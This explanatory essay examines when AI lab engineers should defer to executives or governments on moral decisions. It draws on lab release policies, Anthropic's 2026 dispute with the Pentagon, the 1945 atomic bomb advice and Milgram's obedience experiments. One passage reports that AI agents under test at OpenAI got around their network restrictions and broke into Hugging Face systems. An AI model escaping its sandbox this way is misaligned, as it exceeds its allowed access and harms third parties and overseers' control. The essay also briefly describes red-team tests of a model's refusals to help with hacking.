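# When technical staff leave moral decisions to leadership in frontier AI projects

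## Who decides in a frontier AI lab, and what it means to defer

Moral deference means acting on someone else's judgment of what is right instead of one's own. In organizations that build powerful technology, technical staff often let executives, officials or military officers decide whether to build, sell or use it, but sometimes they refuse to go along. Historians have described both responses in nuclear weapons programs, and psychologists have studied obedience to authority in experiments. The issue now arises in frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

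Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, train, test or secure an AI system but do not set the company's policy. Leadership means the people with authority over what the company builds and how others use it. These are executives and boards, and also officials and commanders when the customer is a state. The line between the two groups is blurry. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI describes the distinction between worker and boss at these companies as a gradient. A research lead who runs a team and sets its tests, but has no final say over a release, falls somewhere in the middle.

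### Who makes which decision

Most decisions in a lab never reach an executive. Technical staff choose training data, write tests and judge whether an odd result deserves a second look. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of which made the release hard to avoid. Research leads decide somewhat larger matters. OpenAI's December 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness listed duties that included modeling threats, running tests of dangerous capabilities and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

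OpenAI and Anthropic have each written down who does what when deciding on a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test the model and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews the results, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without them. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin,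 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so some of these details may change.

Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, its own experts draft a regular report on the risks of its models, and the company asks other staff to criticize it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects board members. Anthropic needs the board and the trust to approve the report only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's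 RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier 2026 version, thought the company could have gone further with little downside, for example by requiring the board to sign off on any model above a certain level of capability.

In both companies, then, technical staff provide the assessment and the chief executive decides what to do about it. Boards do use their formal power, but apparently not all of it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which had four members when Fortune (2025) described it, can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, reports this testimony and notes that all the committee's members are part-time.

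Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the directors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. That would give staff some formal weight in a dispute between the founders and the trust, but none over an ordinary release.

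Some decisions are made outside the company. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US Defense Department use its models on a classified network. On March 3, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not get to decide how the military used the models. They might approve of one military operation and object to another, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (Business Today, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal*, 2026). An OpenAI engineer who leaves such questions to Altman is therefore in effect leaving them to the government, because Altman has deferred to it.

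### Deference and its look-alikes

Suppose, for example, that an engineer has to test whether a new model helps people break into computer networks. Half the tests have run and nothing alarming has turned up, but the other half need another week. Her director tells her to sign off today because a competitor is about to release, and she signs.

She may agree with the director. She has thought about the missing tests, doubts that they would change anything, and thinks they aren't worth a week's delay. If he changed his mind and told her to wait, she would think he was making a mistake.

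Or she is afraid of losing her job. She believes the release is wrong, but signs against her own judgment because she has a mortgage, or a visa that depends on the job. She would refuse if she had real protection from dismissal.

She may also not have noticed that there was anything to decide, because she saw only a form that needed a signature and unfinished tests that were a scheduling problem. She would then be surprised if a friend asked her that evening whether she had done the right thing.

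An engineer who defers to her director about a release sees that it could hurt strangers, and she may even suspect that it is wrong. But he has more experience and it is his job to make these decisions, so she relies on his judgment instead of her own. If he changed his mind, she would change course with him and feel no contradiction.

An engineer's signature looks the same whether she was afraid, deferred to leadership, noticed nothing, or agreed. The reason she signed matters because each case calls for a different remedy. A law against retaliation would free the frightened engineer to object, but it would do nothing for the one who deferred, because she was never thinking about retaliation. Better training might help the one who noticed nothing. Asking people afterwards is an unreliable way to learn their reasons, since someone who was frightened may prefer to remember that she trusted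 her boss, and after a disaster someone who agreed has every reason to say that she only followed instructions. The motives also mix. A person can start out afraid and talk herself into trusting leadership because trust is more comfortable.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how easily an outsider could pick the wrong explanation. Between May and July, AI agents that the company was testing got around their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. On this account, deference does not explain those first weeks, because nobody had yet seen a decision to pass to leadership. By late June, staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests, and Not For Private Gain quotes their advice that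 stopping "was not required". The public record does not show whether they agreed among themselves that the risk was small or assumed that ordering a halt was someone else's decision.

### Factual questions and moral ones

How likely a model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be are factual questions, however hard they are to answer. Whether the risk is acceptable is a moral question, and so is who may accept it on behalf of the people who would be harmed. An engineer defers morally when she lets the chief executive's view that the risk is worth running replace her own. Trusting a biologist's estimate of how much a model could help a bioterrorist is ordinary division of labor, because she is relying on the biologist only for facts.

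OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, provides an unusually clear example. It reports that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with suitable tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This was a factual finding, supported by evidence such as a working attack Astra had built that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI also tested the safeguards by trying to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The tests could inform that conclusion, but how much protection is sufficient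 is a matter of judgment. Someone had to decide that the model's benefits to its users, including those who defend networks, justified the risk from the remaining 8.5%, given the further layers of monitoring.

The Defense Department made much the same distinction in its dealings with OpenAI. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, the department would listen to the company's expertise on what the technology can do, but did not want its opinions on whether particular military actions were good ideas. A lab that accepts those terms still makes a moral decision when it signs the contract. Anthropic, negotiating with the same department, had insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

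In practice, questions of fact and value overlap. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". When facts need that much interpretation, the people who interpret them also influence the moral decision. An engineer who chooses which tests count, or when to stop testing, narrows what the chief executive will think there is to decide, even if the engineer claims only to report the numbers.

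### How technical the leaders are

Frontier AI labs are a poor fit for the popular explanation that bad decisions about technology happen because the people in charge do not understand it, and that the remedy is to get their staff's knowledge to the top. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, co-authored an influential 2020 study of how language models improve with size, data and computing power. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for predicting the structure of proteins. Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which employees of AI companies asked the US government that July to help develop ways of pacing AI development. Leaders like these can follow a junior researcher's warning in full detail. Altman, who came to OpenAI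 from investing in start-ups, is a partial exception, but he has senior scientists around him.

The gap widens further from the laboratory, though not always for lack of training. Kolter is a computer scientist, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes his committee, added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. But the committee's part-time members lack time and a view of daily work, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Anthropic's trust draws more on other professions. Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and described another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as having a background in law, governance and international affairs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not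 like an AI safety body. That is a fair worry about factual questions, but it has less force for moral ones, where a former central banker may have thought harder than most engineers about imposing risks on the public. Ministers and generals are usually furthest from the technical detail and depend on the labs to explain what a model can and cannot do.

Staff may also defer more to leaders who are technical experts. An engineer whose boss cannot read a test report has an obvious reason to hold on to her own opinion. If her boss helped invent the method, she no longer has that reason, and she can easily go from thinking "he understands the model better than I do" to thinking "he knows better than I do whether we should release it". That inference is wrong, because skill at building models does not make anyone an authority on what risks other people should bear. How often staff make it is uncertain,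 but it is probably more common in labs led by exceptional scientists than in companies led by ordinary managers.

### Voice, exit and whistleblowing

Staff who do not defer have other options. The economist Albert Hirschman named two in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how customers and members respond when a firm, an organization or a state gets worse. Voice means trying to change an organization's decision from within, and exit means leaving because of what the organization does. The engineer with the unfinished tests uses voice if she asks the director's superior for the extra week, and exit if she resigns over the answer.

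Technical staff can object publicly, whether they stay or resign. After OpenAI made a deal with the Defense Department, Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at the company, criticized the deal on social media and called some of its safeguards "window dressing", Fortune (2026) reported. He kept his job title and stood by his objection. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that the labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

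Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. The insider may stay or leave, so whistleblowing can accompany either voice or exit. It differs from both because it reveals information that outsiders don't have. Gao was arguing about a contract that the public already knew of. If the engineer told a regulator that half the tests had never run, she would be revealing something only insiders knew. Brookings lists one such case, in which AI staff asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, to investigate their own company.

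## When it is reasonable to leave a moral decision to leaders

The engineer who signs off on half-finished tests because she trusts her director may be acting reasonably. The case for deferring to him rests on four premises: he has legitimate authority over releases, he knows things about the decision that she doesn't, organizations fail if everyone acts on private judgment, and her skill at testing models does not make her an expert on right and wrong. All four are true in some workplaces, but each supports less deference than it first seems to.

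### Legitimate authority

A leader can have the right to make a decision even when the decision is wrong. Someone who thinks a tax is unfair still has a reason to pay it if an elected legislature passed it. The philosopher David Estlund extended this idea to war in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007). He argued that a soldier can have a duty to fight even if the war is unjust, as long as the order comes from a democratic process that honestly tried to judge the war correctly. He compared the soldier to a jailer, who should carry out the sentence after a fair trial even when the jury has made a mistake.

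A chief executive gets his authority from the owners, on whose behalf a board appoints him, and from employees, who agree to follow his instructions when they take the job. That gives him the right to spend the company's money and direct its staff, but it doesn't obviously give him the right to expose strangers to danger, because the owners never had that right to hand over.

Defenders of executive authority can answer that the people put at risk by a release have a say through the law. Carmakers and airlines also impose risks on the public, and legislatures allow it as long as the companies follow safety rules. An executive who obeys those rules therefore acts with some of the legislature's authority. This is a good reply where the rules are strict, as they are for new drugs, which a company can't sell in the United States until a federal regulator has approved them. Frontier AI models don't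 need such approval, so OpenAI's chief executive has very little of the legislature's authority when he accepts the remaining risk of a release.

### What leaders know

The director may know that a competitor will release a model with weaker safeguards on Monday, or that a government laboratory has already run the missing tests in secret. If so, the engineer is judging the decision on incomplete information, and she might agree with him if she knew what he knows.

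But she knows which tests haven't run and what such tests usually turn up, and he probably knows this only from a summary. He can also end any argument by saying that she would agree if she knew what he knows. She can't check that claim, and a leader with no secret information can make it too.

Some secrets do matter, and a staff member whose leader cites one can do more than believe him blindly or ignore him. She can ask whether the undisclosed fact affects the decision, and whether anyone outside his chain of command has seen it and agrees. She can also ask herself whether any fact could change her mind. If she objects because a release seems hasty, news about a competitor might. If she objects to helping a government spy on its own citizens, secret information is less likely to change her mind, because her objection doesn't depend on the details of one operation.

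### When everyone decides alone

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, makes the argument about private judgment precise. Suppose that 20 people at a lab could each publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, and that publishing them would be a disaster. Each person has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of disaster. One remedy the paper discusses is moral deference, in which each person goes along with the group or an institution even while disagreeing with it.

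The calculation applies when one person's act is enough and nobody can undo it. An engineer who declines to sign a report isn't in that position, since the director can sign it himself or ask her colleague. The same arithmetic is a reason not to defer when the task is to catch a mistake. If a release is dangerous and each of 20 independent reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing, the chance that all of them miss it is less than one in a thousand. If 19 of them defer to the twentieth, that chance rises to 70%. Real reviewers share training and blind spots, so the gap would be smaller, but probably still large.

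A company can keep much of both benefits by asking staff to judge for themselves before a decision and to follow it afterwards. The engineer would tell the director what she thinks, perhaps tell his superior too, and go along with the release if they overruled her. This rule is fair for most disputes, but it fails when speaking up is dangerous or when leadership has already decided before it asks.

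### Trusting another person's moral judgment

To defer to her director on a moral question, the engineer needs some reason to think he judges such questions better than she does, for example because he has made many similar decisions and seen how they turned out. Her own lack of moral expertise is no reason to defer, because technical skill doesn't provide that expertise and neither does a promotion.

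Philosophers disagree about whether an engineer should take a leader's word on a moral question, as she would take a biologist's word about a virus. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), pointed out that people find these two kinds of reliance very different. It is normal to take a friend's word that a farm keeps its pigs in small cages, but it seems odd to know everything relevant about the farm and still believe that eating pork is wrong only because the friend thinks so.

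In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills explained why deferring to others on moral questions seems odd. She argued that people who take someone's word that an act is wrong may gain moral knowledge but not moral understanding. They don't grasp why the act is wrong, so they can't explain it or work out what to do when the case changes. Hills also thought that people who defer in this way don't act for the reasons that make an act right, and so deserve less credit for it. In a lab, the loss of understanding matters more than the loss of credit. An engineer who knows only that her director approved releasing a model with missing hacking tests can't tell whether it is acceptable to release the next one with missing biological weapons tests.

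In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch imagined having to decide whether to support a war, knowing that a friend judges such questions more reliably than he does. If he follows his own opinion, he is more likely to support an unjust war, which would harm other people. Enoch thought he should defer to the friend, because those people's interests should matter more to him than the satisfaction of working out the answer himself.

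Enoch has the better argument when a decision could harm strangers. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients wouldn't much care whether the engineer had understood her own reasons. But his argument works only if she can tell who the better judge is, and McGrath explains why that is difficult in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). The engineer can't check a director's moral judgments against an independent record of the truth, the way she could check a forecaster's predictions against the weather. She has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether he admits past mistakes and whether he profits from one answer. A director whose bonus depends on the release date does badly on the second test, and an engineer who owns shares in the company may not do much better. By Enoch's reasoning, she should then defer to someone with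 less at stake, who might have no authority over her.

### The Scientific Panel in June 1945

In the last months of the Second World War, four physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb had to advise on its use. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton made up the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and science administrators led by Secretary of War Henry Stimson. The committee was preparing recommendations for President Truman, and the panel reported to it on June 16, a month before the first test.

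Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) noted in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that scientists on the project disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration of the bomb, while others hoped that immediate military use would save American lives. The four-man panel leaned toward military use. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its members also wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

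The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The four scientists could have an opinion without special competence, and the committee had asked for it. The disclaimer may also refer mainly to the long-term control of atomic energy, since it begins with the "general aspects" of its use. But very little of the recommendation concerned physics. Whether a demonstration would end the war depended on how Japan's leaders would react, and whether the alternatives were acceptable was a moral question. Physicists could estimate the chance that the bomb would fail in front of an audience. The committee had discussed that risk on May 31, when Lawrence suggested a demonstration, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*. On the rest, the four had no more expertise than other well-informed citizens, but the committee received their view as the advice of its Scientific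 Panel.

The disclaimer also undercut colleagues who claimed that building the bomb gave them a say in its use, such as those who had just asked for a demonstration in the Franck Report, while leaving the panel's recommendation to use the bomb in place. Yet if scientists had no special competence in these matters, the panel's opinion deserved no more weight than that of these colleagues.

It is harder to tell whether the panel was deferring. The timing suggests that it might have been. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that by June 1 the committee had agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and that some historians believe Truman made his decision that same day. But Byers also finds the panel's answer unsurprising given its members. Compton wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of totalitarian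 governments, and Oppenheimer was deeply involved with the group that chose the targets. This suggests agreement at least as much as deference, although Byers considers Oppenheimer's sympathies unclear. The four were also willing to give political advice. They recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. On August 17, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they gave Stimson their opinions on the future of national security in the *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (1945).

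According to the Department of Energy, the committee agreed with the panel on June 21 that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. Officials could now cite the scientists' advice, while the scientists could leave the political problems to them. Such an arrangement is reasonable only if someone is still weighing the question, and the officials had largely finished weighing it before the scientists replied.

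### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's executives refused to defer to the government on how it could use the company's model, Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed in detail. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label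 meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems.

The government's main argument was about democratic authority. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that defense officials objected above all to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. This argument resembles Estlund's about soldiers. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they can't remove Amodei. Defense officials also feared that Anthropic would raise questions at a critical moment, which the company denied.

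Government lawyers later put more weight on trust. In May, one told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group on the government's side, made a related argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the military faces too much uncertainty when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over lawful uses, but accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

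Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the two restrictions on partly factual and partly moral grounds. Anthropic believed from its testing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, so lawful surveillance could still violate Americans' rights. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Anthropic was therefore claiming a right to withhold its product, which is much narrower than a right to decide how the military fights.

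A company's refusal to supply the government comes closer to setting policy when there are few other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many vendors who had never raised such concerns, so Anthropic's refusal alone did not block anything. But Axios reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he would draw the same red lines, and some employees of OpenAI and Google were urging their own executives to resist the Pentagon. If every capable lab had refused, a handful of executives would in effect have set national policy. OpenAI instead reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days.

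Anthropic's position had another weak point. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. A company that grants exceptions during an operation has some power over it. But Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the Northern District of California's order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage limits. She also found that the company had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not see how the department used Claude.

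Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. On August 27, Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had unlawfully imposed the penalties without first giving it a hearing. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she decided that Anthropic was not one. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was hostile. She wrote that the department could choose any AI supplier but could not impose these penalties.

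On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read that law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to keep it from working, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Anthropic had argued that it could not access a deployed model, but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the military will need new versions. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, also worried that overly restricted models could shut down during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

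The two courts disagree most directly about retaliation. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, while the appeals court concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Their readings of the two laws are compatible, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the broader law at deceptive acts of subversion. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling makes open contract terms look like a security threat.

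Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20, Morse considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

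Neither court decided whether Anthropic was morally right to refuse. But if the September ruling stands, other companies' decisions will be harder to interpret. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A lab that signs to avoid the label is like the engineer who is afraid of losing her job, and its agreement is poor evidence that it trusts the government's judgment.

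### Conditions for reasonable deference

Leaving a moral decision to a leader is defensible when the leader's authority extends to the people who will bear the risk, and when there is some evidence besides the leader's word that the leader has better knowledge or judgment. The person who defers should also have had a chance to object before the decision, and somebody should be able to correct it later. Deference can be justified with one of these conditions missing if the risk is small and reversible, but all of them are necessary if many people could die.

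The strongest reason to defer to executives of frontier AI labs is their knowledge, since many of them are scientists themselves. Their weakest claim is to authority, because the people whom a cyberattack or an engineered disease would harm did not choose them, and no regulator approves their releases on the public's behalf. Their judgment is also open to doubt because many of them own shares whose value depends on the releases they approve. Their decisions can be corrected to some extent, since a body such as OpenAI's part-time safety committee can step in, but such a body sees little of the daily work.

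The engineer is no more elected than the chief executive, and she may own shares too. The weakness of the executives' authority is therefore a better argument for outside approval than for giving each employee a veto. Until there is such approval, she can withhold her own work without claiming to decide for everyone, much as Anthropic withheld Claude from two uses.

An elected government has a far stronger claim to decide for the public, but it can fail to meet the other conditions. Hegseth negotiated for months, then set a three-day deadline and imposed penalties without a prior hearing. The appeals court excused the lack of advance notice, partly because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards. A chance to respond afterwards may be enough in law, but someone deciding whether to trust a leader's moral judgment has reason to want the hearing first.

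For the engineer with the unfinished tests, a lot depends on how the company will release the model. If it runs only on the company's servers, leadership can withdraw it when something goes wrong, so she could reasonably leave the decision to her director once she has told him and someone above him exactly what is missing. If the company is about to publish the weights, nobody will be able to take them back, and her trust in the director is not a good enough reason to sign.

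## What experiments on obedience show

People also follow authorities when doing so is hard to defend. The best-known evidence comes from Yale University, where the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether volunteers would give a stranger dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Most did in the most famous version of his experiment, but almost nobody did in some other versions. These differences are more useful for understanding organizations than the famous result. Psychologists still disagree about why people gave the shocks.

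### Milgram's procedure

In the experiments Milgram (1974) describes in *Obedience to Authority*, a person comes to a laboratory and receives instructions that conflict more and more with conscience. The experimenter observes how far the person goes before refusing.

In the experiment described in Milgram (1963), each volunteer arrived for what he thought was a study of memory and met an actor posing as a second volunteer. The two drew lots to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but the experimenter had rigged the draw so that the real volunteer was always the teacher. The experimenter attached electrodes to the learner in the next room, then sat the teacher at a fake shock generator. It had 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock".

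The teacher read out pairs of words and tested whether the learner remembered them. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch, 15 volts higher than the last. The learner received no shocks but acted as if he did. In the best-known version, the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start. At 150 volts he said his heart was bothering him and demanded to leave, at 330 volts he screamed, and after that he stopped answering.

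If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four prompts to use in order:

1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused after the fourth prompt, the session ended.

In this version, 26 of 40 people (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) recounts that psychiatrists had predicted about one in a thousand would do so. Most of the ordinary people Milgram asked thought they themselves would go no further than 135 volts.

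### What made people stop

Milgram ran 23 versions between August 1961 and May 1962. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, went back to his handwritten data sheets and compared 21 of them, with 740 participants. Across all of these, 43.6% of people went to the maximum, so most refused at some point. These are the versions that bear most on organizations:

| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
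|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, with heart trouble | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two fellow teachers urge the volunteer to go on | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| A fellow teacher presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Volunteer chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
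| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |

The fellow teachers were actors too. When two of them refused to continue, nearly every volunteer also refused, but when two of them pushed for more shocks, the obedience rate rose only slightly. A volunteer who sees someone else refuse learns that refusing is possible and that nothing terrible happens. Pressure from peers to continue adds less, probably because the experimenter is already applying plenty.

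Almost everyone continued when they only had to read out the words while somebody else pressed the switch that gave the shocks. Most work in a large organization is more like this supporting role than like pressing the switch.

Compliance fell when authority was weak or divided. Fewer than a quarter of volunteers gave the maximum shock when the experimenter was out of the room. Most stopped when one experimenter told them to stop and another told them to continue. The count in the table comes from the second part of that version, because the first part ended at 150 volts. Only one in 40 gave the maximum shock when volunteers chose the level themselves, so a wish to hurt people can't explain the famous result. *Meta-Milgram* found that explicit instructions to increase the shocks had a stronger effect than anything else Milgram varied.

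These comparisons have weaknesses. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, and Milgram devised the versions as he went along instead of changing one thing at a time. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prompts. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and someone who thinks the learner is acting isn't obeying a harmful order. But the effects of refusing peers and missing instructions are so large that these problems are unlikely to fully explain them.

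### Agentic state or engaged followership

Milgram thought that people facing an authority can enter an agentic state, in which they see themselves as the authority's instruments and no longer feel responsible for what they do. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued with Milgram's experiment because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals and believed that the research was worth the harm. This view is known as engaged followership. Haslam and Reicher quote one participant who was "happy to have been of service".

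The disagreement affects how to make engineers more careful. If they behave like people in an agentic state, a lab could do this by making them feel responsible for what they build. If they are engaged followers, they may already feel responsible, and even proud, and someone would have to persuade them that the company's mission doesn't justify the risk.

Milgram was almost certainly wrong to think that obedient people concentrate so hard on the task that they lose sight of the learner. His participants sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, put 40 students through a simulation with a computer-generated learner. The students stressed the correct answer as they read out the options, as if to help him avoid a shock, and did so more than a comparison group who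 read the same words with no learner present. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues consider this a refutation of Milgram's "agentic state". It does refute the idea that obedient people forget about the victim, but not the idea that they hold whoever gave the order responsible, since someone can do that while knowing that a person is suffering.

Haslam and Reicher point out that only the last of the experimenter's four prompts is clearly an order, and that it almost never worked. Participants were more likely to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it. If they had been in a state of obedience, the order should have worked best.

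Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that people heard the fourth prompt only after resisting the first three, so they were already the most stubborn participants and might have refused any further prompt. But they point to another study that gave different people different prompts, in which the direct order still worked worst. They also restaged Milgram's experiment with 14 professional actors, who stayed in character but didn't know what the experiment involved. Nine of the ten who heard the fourth prompt stopped immediately. This evidence is weaker because the actors may have done what they thought their characters would do, and they too had already resisted the earlier prompts.

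Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, interpret the prompts differently. A polite request from a professor can feel like a command, just as "could you send me that today?" does when it comes from a boss. The fourth prompt was not only bossy but also false, because the experimenter had told participants at the start that they could leave whenever they wanted. Giving different prompts to different people doesn't separate these two problems, because the fourth prompt is still both an order and obviously untrue. So the prompts show that bullying works badly, but not that people continued because they believed in the science.

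Recordings of the sessions raise further doubts about engaged followership. David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University, listened to tapes of 140 sessions. The Open University's *'Please continue'* reports that the experimenter said "please continue" far more often than the other three prompts combined, and that it almost always worked. The experimenter rarely tried to inspire or bully participants, and they tended to leave when he argued with them.

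*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Kaposi and a colleague then checked 136 recordings to see whether participants followed the rules of the supposed memory test. Each shock was part of a five-step sequence that included announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. None of the people who went to 450 volts followed every step throughout. On average they broke the rules in 48.4% of sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it. Someone who cared about the memory research should have noticed that this ruined it. Stress may explain some of the mistakes, but if so, these people were acting more out of stress than out of commitment to the science.

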